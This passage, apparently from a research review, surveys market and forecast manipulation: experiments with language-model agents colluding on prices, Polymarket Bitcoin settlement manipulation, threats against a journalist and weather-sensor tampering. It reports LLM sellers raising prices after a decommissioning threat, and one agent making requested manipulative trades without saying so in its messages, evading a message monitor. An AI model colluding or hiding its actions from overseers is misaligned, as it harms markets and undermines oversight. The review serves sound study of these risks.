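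The effect of the horizon was clearest in the pricing game, when the model Qwen3-0.6B trained against a rival that undercut it. With a discount factor of 0, it learned to charge roughly the competitive price. With a factor of 0.9, it learned to match the rival's cuts, and two copies of the resulting model then kept prices at about the monopoly level. This agrees with the theory that restraint is worthwhile only if later profits count.

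High prices alone do not show that either firm is deterring the other from cutting prices. Tran and Yu tested for deterrence by copying a running market, forcing one firm to cut its price in the copy, and comparing the other firm's responses. Models trained against a rival that always copied their last price also earned monopoly profits when paired with themselves, but they did not respond to price cuts, so a firm could have increased its profit by cutting its price. Models trained against the undercutting rival did respond, but their responses made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs.

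In Kyle's market, one model learned to order exactly the number that its prompt gave as the asset's value. It earned about 15% more than the competitive profit, which looked like collusion, but it did the same when it traded alone and when training counted only the current period. Earlier work on collusion among reinforcement learners also found high profits without a strategy to protect them.

None of the trained models learned to start a price war against the rival that undercut them, although a price war would have deterred the rival and been profitable. The models rarely tried one, so training had little to reinforce. They were very small, and larger models might explore more widely. Tran and Yu prompted agents without training them further. GPT-5.5 traded at about the competitive level, and only one of nine pricing agents punished price cuts.

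#### Adding pressure

*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) studied five sellers and five buyers, all run by GPT-4.1, over 30 rounds. Each lot of metal was worth $80 to a seller and $100 to a buyer, so the competitive price was $90. Every agent's goal was to maximise profit, and the sellers could message one another.

In one version, the chief executive also sent the sellers a message that management was tracking the average price of their completed trades and would decommission sellers that failed to maintain healthy margins. The sellers coordinated more from the start, and the average trade price rose from $90.52 to $96.26. A warning that a regulator was monitoring their messages lowered the price to $86.24 when used alone, but made almost no difference when combined with the chief executive's message.

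The pressure did not raise profits. The sellers' average total profit was $378 with the message and $451 without it, a difference well within the margin of error. One likely reason is that the message introduced a new score. A seller can raise its average trade price by refusing low bids, even if it then sells much less. The averages suggest that the number of trades fell by nearly half. The experiment therefore shows that the agents responded to a threat and a stated measure, but it is weaker evidence of whether a stronger profit motive leads to collusion.

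Agrawal and colleagues also turned off the sellers' messages while keeping their goal the same. The sellers then coordinated less, and the average trade price was $87.71. Allowing messages raised the average price but, again, not the total profit.

#### Changing only the wording

Margolin (2026), in *A Push Down the Mountain*, changed the wording of requests to collude while keeping the market fixed. The simulation used chats and price data connected with a lawsuit over silver price manipulation. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, played a Deutsche Bank trader told to serve clients, manage risk and maximise profit. At six points in each run, a UBS trader asked it to help push the price in a particular direction.

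| Wording of the request | Share of requests the agent went along with |
|---|---|
| Neutral | 5% |
| Both banks will gain | 10% |
| Both will gain, thanks to the agent | 18% |
| Both banks will lose | 25% |
| Both will lose, and it depends on the agent | 33% |

Each figure covers 60 requests in ten runs. The difference between neutral and joint-gain wording could easily be due to chance, but the other three differences are statistically significant. Going along meant trading in the direction UBS had requested, which does not prove an intention to collude.

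The agent went along mostly in January, when doing so earned it no more than refusing. The wording had changed how willing the agent was to act without making the action more profitable. Pressure from the agent's own management, in a memo reporting a recent profit or loss, made the agent trade 10 to 19 times as much before the first chat but did not make it collude more.

The agent's messages did not reliably match its trades. When UBS warned of joint losses, the agent agreed to 18 of the 60 requests but did not then trade as asked. When UBS put the responsibility on it, the agent made 20 of the requested trades without agreeing to them in writing, so a monitor that read only the agent's messages would have missed them.

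The effect of wording may depend on the model. Ministral 3 14B complied with 27% of neutral requests and between 13% and 33% of the others, and the differences were not significant. Margolin ran only five episodes per wording with this model, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### When better forecasts lose money

Better forecasting would give an agent an honest alternative to influence if it reliably raised profits, but forecasting skill and profit often come apart.

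Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Forecasting*, applied five trading rules to an archive of one system's Polymarket forecasts. The forecasts, markets and prices were the same for every rule. Staking $10 on every apparently favourable contract lost 10.7%. Staking more when the forecast was further from the market price lost 55.5%. Their own system, which rejected doubtful trades and staked a quarter of the Kelly amount, gained 15.9%.

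The second rule did badly because it bet most where the forecaster disagreed most with the market, and the forecaster was often very wrong in those cases. The best rule's gain of $131 is weak evidence of skill. It came from 42 trades, some of which had not yet settled, and the forecasts behind them had a Brier score of 0.258 on the settled contracts, slightly worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 0.5. The replay also assumed that trades didn't move prices, so no rule could profit by moving them.

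Training for accuracy can reduce profit. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small language model to predict whether Bitcoin's price would rise, fall or stay flat the next day. The main reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training made the model more accurate but lowered its return in a trading simulation. Wang and colleagues give the return of the most accurate version as −14.8%.

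The model received the same reward for a correct answer on a quiet day as on a day when the price moved sharply. A trader who gains 1% on each of nine days and loses 15% on the tenth is right 90% of the time but loses about 7% overall. Jang and colleagues call the result "reward hacking", but the model did what it was rewarded for, and the fault lay in using that reward for trading.

A different accuracy score may suit trading better. In *Outcome-Based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter model to forecast prediction-market questions and greatly improved the calibration of its probabilities. They estimated that its bets would have returned more than 10% in a simulation of Polymarket. A prediction-market trader can use a good probability directly by comparing it with the price, while a Bitcoin trader also needs to know how far the price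 will move.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026) tested more recent agents, and no run of any agent produced a statistically significant alpha, which is the return left after subtracting what the agent earned from exposure to the market. A simple trend-following rule made more money than every agent. GPT-5.6 Luna could recall events from 2022 but did not profit from them when trading in that period.

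Poor trading results are weak evidence that an agent lacks an incentive to manipulate markets, because profiting from secret interference takes no forecasting skill. But they may indicate that the agent would also be bad at manipulation.

### What payments, prompts and training can show

Paying people gives them a real motive, so the experiments with paid manipulators can show that a particular stake leads people to try to move a price. The payments are usually small. In Bao and colleagues' experiment, a participant who forecast perfectly in all 50 rounds would have earned about €22. People also make mistakes and may never notice a profitable strategy, such as the joint push in the trading markets, so their failure to use it does not show that a more capable optimiser would miss it.

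A prompt describes a goal to a language model but does not pay it, and the model's response depends on how earlier training taught it to treat instructions. Lopez-Lira, in *Can Large Language Models Trade?*, found that language-model traders followed their assigned strategies even at a loss and did not pursue profit unless told to. Experiments with prompts can therefore help predict what an agent will do when a customer gives it a similar instruction, but they cannot show what behaviour long training on profit would produce. Margolin's results also suggest that researchers should try several wordings and several models before attributing behaviour to the objective.

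Training a system with rewards comes closest to testing what behavior an objective produces, because it changes the system itself. But training can reinforce only behavior that the system tries. When Tran and Yu forced price wars into training, the model learned to wage them, though in three of four runs it did so mostly in situations like those where they had forced them. A trained system that does not manipulate a market may have learned that manipulation does not increase its reward, or it may never have tried manipulation.

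None of the studies covered here varies the objective, the horizon and the available actions separately in the same market. Several vary one of them:

| Study | What the researchers varied | Main limit on the comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Bao and colleagues | Pay for accuracy, profit or either | The available actions changed with the pay, and every payoff covered one round |
| Tran and Yu | Whether training counted later profits | The objective was always profit |
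| Agrawal and colleagues | Whether sellers could send messages | The objective was always profit, over the same 30 rounds |
| Margolin | The wording of requests and memos | The agent's basic instructions and available trades stayed the same |

Researchers could adapt Bao and colleagues' market to separate the three. Participants would forecast and trade, knowing from the start whether they would be paid only for accuracy or only for profit. Positions would carry over between rounds, and pay would depend either on each round alone or on the final total. Other groups would forecast without being able to trade, or would forecast and trade while also being able to send messages. The group paid only for accuracy but able to trade might be the most informative, since its members could try to hold the price at their own forecasts.

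## Records: bettors, traders and shareholders in real markets

Real markets have larger stakes than laboratory experiments, but nobody assigns the traders their objectives, so observers have to infer motives from orders, profits or messages. The cases here show which incentives people and firms act on, but they are not direct evidence of what an AI system would try to do.

### Five-minute bets on Bitcoin

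On 12 February 2026, Polymarket launched a contract that pays $1 if Bitcoin's price at the end of a five-minute window is at least as high as at the start. A new window begins every five minutes, day and night. At first, the contract settled by comparing a single price reading at the start of the window with another at the end. Both readings came from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader who held the contract could therefore try to change its payout by trading Bitcoin just before the window ended, much as the manipulator does in Kumar and Seppi's model of futures.

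Dai and colleagues, who developed the model of this contract described earlier, looked for signs of such trading on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. Binance's price usually stays within a few hundredths of a percent of Chainlink's. They measured net order flow, the difference in value between purchases and sales by traders who accepted a quoted price. They compared net order flow in the last ten seconds of each window with that in the first 250 seconds. They did this for the 100 days before Polymarket offered any of these short contracts and for the first 56 days of the five-minute contract.

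After the launch, late order flow relative to the earlier part of the window was 50% larger than before. Late price changes were 15% larger. About a tenth of the price change in the last ten seconds reversed in the next ten, which had not happened before the launch. News about Bitcoin should move the price permanently, but an order meant only to affect settlement isn't based on news, so its effect should fade.

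The late trading also depended on the odds. In about 6% of windows, the Polymarket price was between $0.40 and $0.60 with ten seconds left, so a small move in Bitcoin could decide the outcome. Late order flow, relative to the rest of the window, was 3.9 times as large in these close contracts as in the others, and about a quarter of the late price change reversed. Programs that happen to trade at five-minute marks could cause a spike at the end of every window, but they would have no reason to trade more when a Polymarket contract was close.

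### Who won and who lost

To find the windows most likely to contain manipulation, Dai and colleagues divided the order flow in the last ten seconds by the typical flow in an earlier ten-second interval. They labelled the top tenth as manipulated, which gave 1,613 windows where this ratio was at least 16. About 44% of these windows fell on weekends, compared with 27% of the others. Trading is thinner on weekends, so the same order moves the price further.

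The late orders often went against the side that Polymarket traders favoured. When they did, favourites that had been priced at $0.90 or more lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary windows. This comparison is weak evidence of motive, because it counts only windows in which heavy trading went against the favourite. Heavy selling for any reason, including real news, would make a bet on a rise more likely to lose. The reversals and the concentration in close contracts are better evidence that the orders were meant to affect settlement.

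Polymarket's trades appear on a public blockchain, so the researchers could calculate the profit of every wallet, or blockchain account. They classified a wallet as a manipulator if it traded in at least five suspect windows and made at least $2,000 from them in total. Of the 243,155 wallets that traded the contract, 821 met both conditions.

| Group of wallets | Profit in 1,613 suspect windows | Profit in 14,460 other windows |
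|---|---|---|
| 821 presumed manipulators | $8.2 million | $0.1 million |
| 227 market makers, who quote prices on both sides | −$0.6 million | $3.1 million |
| 242,107 others, mostly small traders | −$7.6 million | −$3.2 million |

The manipulators in this table were inferred from their profits. Even without manipulation, some wallets would have made $2,000 in the suspect windows by luck, and their luck would not have carried over to the other windows. Selecting wallets by profit could therefore produce part of the contrast between $8.2 million and $0.1 million. A better test would choose the wallets using half of the suspect windows and measure their profits in the other half. The total also depends on the thresholds, ranging from $4.1 million to $10.0 million across the 20 combinations that Dai and colleagues tried.

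The blockchain does not show who placed the Binance orders, and the profits leave out fees and the cost of trading Bitcoin. A rough calculation suggests that the scheme could still be profitable. In suspect windows with late buying, net purchases in the last ten seconds came to about $1.7 million. The 821 wallets gained an average of $5,096 per suspect window, enough to cover a 0.3% loss on that amount of Bitcoin.

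### Could the traders have been hedging?

A market maker who has sold many contracts on a rise will lose money if Bitcoin goes up, and can offset the risk by buying Bitcoin. Such purchases might push the price over the line without anyone intending it. Dai and colleagues give three reasons to doubt this explanation:

- When one side is nearly certain to win, a small move in Bitcoin hardly changes the contract's value, so there is little to hedge. Yet heavy late orders also arrived in these windows and often preceded a reversal of the expected result.
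- The market makers' exposure grew steadily through the window, but total net buying on Binance was still close to zero after 215 of the 300 seconds.
- In windows with late buying, the market makers had sold about 1,350 more contracts on a rise than they had bought. They could lose at most about $1,350, which seems far too little to explain $1.7 million of Bitcoin purchases.

The argument from size is weaker than it looks, because a textbook hedge at even odds would be larger than the purchases on Binance. With ten seconds left, Bitcoin typically moved about another 0.02%. At even odds, a rise of 0.01% would then add about 19 percentage points to the probability that the contract pays, costing the seller of 1,350 contracts about $257. The seller would need about $2.6 million of Bitcoin to gain $257 from the same rise. The hedge would be about a quarter as large at odds of 95%, and less than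 a tenth as large at 99%.

Few market makers would want such a hedge, because trading costs of 0.01% each way would total more than $500 to protect $1,350. The timing is also evidence against hedging, although the amount of Bitcoin needed grows sharply near the end of a window when the outcome is close. Manipulation remains the better explanation for the whole pattern, but hedging may explain some of the late trading in contracts with close outcomes.

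### Longer contracts and average prices

Polymarket had launched a similar fifteen-minute contract in October 2025, four months before the five-minute one. It settles at every third five-minute mark, so Dai and colleagues compared those marks with the others. Because some programs trade every quarter of an hour anyway, they subtracted the difference that existed before the launch. The contract raised late order flow by only about 7%. It had no detectable effect on the size of late price changes, and no reversal followed.

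Their model predicts less manipulation of longer contracts because fewer of them are close at the end. That probably cannot explain the whole difference. If a price moves at random, tripling the window makes a close finish only about 1.7 times rarer. The model also predicts that a manipulator would still act in close fifteen-minute contracts, but even those showed at most a modest rise in late trading. Traders also had only a third as many of these contracts to exploit each day, and they may have needed time to discover the scheme. Once both types of contract were trading, reversals were larger when both settled at the same time, which makes sense if moving the price once could make money on both.

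The change in the settlement rule is a better test, because it concerns the same five-minute contract. Polymarket began settling on a 30-second average on 7 August 2026 and on a 60-second average a week later. Dai and colleagues compared the 79 days before the change with the first 79 days of the 60-second average:

- Late order flow fell from 30% above its original level to 13% above it.
- Before the change, late order flow was 3.3 times as large in close contracts as in others. Afterwards there was no detectable difference.
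- When heavy late orders went against a favourite with a price of at least $0.90, the favourite lost 27% of the time before the change and 2.5% afterwards.
- The profit rule picked out 921 wallets in the earlier period. They had made $7.4 million in suspect windows, but made only $8,000 in such windows after the change.

The last two results were partly predictable, because an average weakens the effect of any late order on the outcome, whatever its motive, and wallets chosen for their past profits will usually do worse later. The fall in late order flow is more informative, because the new rule did not stop anyone from buying Bitcoin in the last ten seconds, yet traders did so less once it was no longer profitable. They also did not appear to spread their orders over the full 60 seconds in close contracts.

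Publicity may also have discouraged them. The first version of the study appeared on 30 June, and Bloomberg reported on it two weeks later, shortly before Polymarket announced the new rule. The change does not distinguish manipulation from hedging either, because averaging also reduces the amount of Bitcoin a market maker needs as a hedge near the end.

### When prices recover

Earlier field evidence suggested that manipulation did little lasting harm. *Manipulating Political Stock Markets* (Rhode and Strumpf, 2006) studied attempts to move the odds in three American election markets.

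On 15 October 2004, the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election on the online exchange TradeSports fell from 54 to 10, on a scale of 0 to 100, within minutes. The exchange attributed the fall to a single investor's large trades. The price recovered in less than an hour. If the investor had bought the contracts back immediately, the trades would have lost more than 10%. A smaller attack in September might have returned 4%, but only if the trader could have bought back at the prices other people got.

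The second market was the election betting centred on Wall Street between 1880 and 1944. In 1916, bettors staked $158 million (in 2000 dollars), more than twice what the campaigns spent. Party operatives bet openly, and their opponents often accused them of trying to make a candidate look stronger. The suspicious bets moved the odds, but the odds returned to near their old level within days. In the third case, Rhode and Strumpf placed random bets on the Iowa Electronic Market in 2000. Their bets made up about 2% of total trading, and prices typically recovered within a few hours.

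The Bitcoin results are compatible with these findings. A price recovery within an hour comes too late to protect a contract that settles within seconds. The TradeSports contract, by contrast, paid according to the election result, which the trader could not change by selling contracts.

The 2004 trader may also have wanted something other than profit. The October attack involved about $20,000 and attracted wide press coverage, including in the *Wall Street Journal*, where a full-page advertisement would have cost $200,000. The trades failed as an investment, but they may have been a cheap way to get publicity for Bush's opponent. The trader's motive is unknown.

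Rasooly and Rozzi could still detect the effects of their trades after 60 days, but their test was more sensitive than the Iowa experiment, which consisted of 15 bets in two linked markets. They randomised trades across 817 markets and could compare the affected prices with untouched ones. They also suggest that small changes last longer because the new price looks plausible. A fall from 54 to 10 without any news looks implausible.

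### Changing the report or the reading

Some bettors try to change the evidence that settles a contract. In *Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill me* (2026), Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of *The Times of Israel*, describes how such bettors targeted him. He reported on 10 March 2026 that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh and injured nobody. Polymarket traders had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day. Under the contract's rules, intercepted missiles did not count, even if they caused damage. The outcome could therefore depend on whether a missile or only debris had landed, and bettors on No wanted Fabian to report debris.

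They began with polite emails asking for a correction. Someone then circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree to one. A bettor offered another journalist part of the winnings to persuade Fabian to change the story. Finally, a man calling himself Haim sent a series of threats. He wrote that Fabian was about to cost his side $900,000, that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him, and that they had found out where he lived and who his siblings were. The *Washington Post* reviewed one of the threatening messages, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fabian did not change the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

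The bettors behaved as the theory of positions predicts. The event was over, so only its record could still change, and only one change would help them. The case also shows the difference between having an incentive and being disposed to act on it. Everyone holding No stood to gain from a correction, but Fabian describes only a handful of people who contacted him, and fewer who threatened him.

The other case concerns a thermometer at Charles de Gaulle Airport, near Paris, whose readings settled Polymarket contracts on the city's daily temperature. On 6 April 2026 it suddenly showed 22°C after an afternoon that had averaged 18°C, and on 15 April it unexpectedly jumped to 22°C again. One user won $14,000 on the first reading and another won $20,000 on the second, according to a CNN report carried by KEYT. Betting on each day was more than double the usual volume for such contracts (Insurance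 Journal, *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets*, 2026).

Météo-France, the national weather service, filed a complaint of tampering with the airport police. It told DL News that it had based the complaint on physical findings from one of its instruments and on sensor data. This makes tampering more likely than the winning bets alone would, but the reports in April did not establish the cause or connect the winners to it. If someone did heat the sensor, they could have profited because a bet on 22°C should be cheap on a day that has stayed near 18°C, and warming one instrument for a few minutes costs very little. Settling bets on an average from several weather stations would make manipulation harder, much as averaging over time did for Bitcoin.

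### Forecasts that changed events

A bettor needs a position to profit from these acts, but a forecast can change events just because people believe it. Sempere collects possible cases, including some added by readers, in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*. The cases vary greatly in strength, and Sempere warns that some are speculative.

| Example | What reportedly happened | How strong it is |
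|---|---|---|
| Ebola, 2014 | A projection of 1.4 million cases by early 2015 helped to prompt an international response, and the worst case did not occur. | Moderate. Later accounts credit the projection, but the outbreak itself was also a reason to act. |
| US election, 2016: turnout | Confident forecasts of a Hillary Clinton victory kept some of her supporters at home. | Weak. Total votes rose in 2020, but many other things had changed. |
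| US election, 2016: the FBI | The FBI's director, James Comey, told Congress that he had reopened an investigation into Clinton's emails. | Fairly strong for his decision, because he acknowledged that expecting her to win was a factor. It does not show that the letter decided the election. |
| Options trading | After economists published the Black-Scholes formula for pricing options, market prices moved towards it. | Disputed. One reader says earlier prices were nearly random, while another repeats an anecdote that they already roughly fitted the theory. |
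| Permanent surnames | States promoted fixed surnames so that they could identify people for taxes and conscription. | Strong as history, but the officials wanted money and recruits, not accurate forecasts. |
| A doubtful Senate poll | A new and unknown pollster put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow. The price of a contract on her re-election fell from $0.78 to as low as $0.63, then ended the day at $0.70. | Fairly strong for the effect on the price, weak on motive. The pollster denied trying to move the market, and a political scientist who investigated thought that mischief was the main aim. |
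| Replication Markets | Contestants coordinated their answers to exploit a score that depended on other people's forecasts. | Fairly strong, because the organisers reported the attack. |

The Ebola projection assumed no further intervention, so it was close to the conditional forecasts described earlier, and the smaller outbreak that followed did not prove it wrong. A forecaster scored on the actual number of cases would have had a reason not to publish a figure that prompted such an effective response.

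Replication Markets is the clearest case of people exploiting a forecasting score. Contestants predicted whether published scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the work. Because the results would take a long time, the organisers awarded early prizes by comparing each forecast with an estimate built from everyone's forecasts. A group that agreed on the same unlikely answers could pull that estimate towards its own forecasts. In one round, a coordinated attack accounted for about a third of the entries. The organisers found that it would have changed some forecasts and won some prizes, though fewer than they had feared. The contestants affected only the standard used to judge forecasts, not the scientific findings.

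One reader of Sempere's collection reports similar manipulation on Metaculus, a forecasting website where some questions resolve according to users' own predictions. The collection also mentions skilled forecasters who concentrate on questions where effort is rewarded, which can improve their scores without changing the events they forecast.

The cases give much more support to the claim that forecasts can affect events than to the claim that forecasters make the world more predictable in order to score well. The collection's only example of a push towards predictability is surnames, and Sempere asks readers for more. Examples may be scarce because the people who publish forecasts seldom control the events, or because a slightly better score is rarely worth much money. Such influence would also be hard to recognise, since a forecaster who had helped to cause a predictable event would appear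 to have forecast it well.

### Shareholders who can change a company

The collection's stock market examples include Third Point, a hedge fund, or private investment fund that can use a wide range of strategies. Its head, Daniel Loeb, is known for buying shares in troubled companies and replacing inefficient managers to make the companies profitable again. Funds that buy a stake and then press for changes are called activist funds.

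An activist fund takes a position first and then tries to raise its value, usually in public and within the law. But a chief executive who had bet against the company's shares could use their power over the company to ruin it and profit, which is one reason for rules against insider trading.

Index funds hold far more shares than activists do. An index fund buys shares in all or most of the companies on a published list, such as the S&P 500 list of large American companies, and holds them for as long as the companies stay on it. The three largest managers of these funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together cast about 25% of the votes at S&P 500 companies, by the law professor Lucian Bebchuk's count in Harvard Magazine's *Index funds defer to corporate management*. Their many votes and long holding periods might seem to give them both the means and the motive to improve these companies.

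Bebchuk and Hirst (2019), in *Index Funds and the Future of Corporate Governance*, argue instead that index fund managers have strong reasons to spend too little on stewardship (monitoring companies, voting and talking to their executives). They argue that the managers also have reasons to defer too readily to those executives. Bebchuk and Hirst reviewed what index funds do and found the evidence, on the whole, consistent with this account.

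The explanation is how much of the gain each manager keeps. Suppose better leadership would raise the value of a $10 billion company by 1%, or $100 million, and achieving it would cost $500,000. The fees below are illustrative.

| | Activist fund | Index fund |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the company | 5% | 20% |
| Gain for the fund's investors, before fees | $5 million | $20 million |
| Manager's fee | 20% of profits | 0.05% of assets a year |
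| Manager's gain | $1 million | $10,000 a year |

The activist manager would make $500,000 after paying for the campaign. The index manager would need 50 years of higher fees to recover the same cost, even without discounting later income. The index fund's investors would gain four times as much as the activist fund's investors, but they do not decide how much the manager spends. Planning further ahead would therefore help only slightly, because the index manager receives so little of each year's benefit.

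Competition weakens the index manager's incentive further. A rival fund that tracks the same index would gain the same percentage without spending anything, so the manager could not use the gain to attract customers. If one company prospers by taking business from another in the index, the fund's investors also lose on the second holding. An activist with a large stake in only the first company does not bear that loss.

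An activist fund with 5% of a company's shares cannot replace the directors without other shareholders' votes. Three index managers that together cast a quarter of the votes can easily tip a close contest, so they may decide the outcome of a campaign that none of them would have paid to start.
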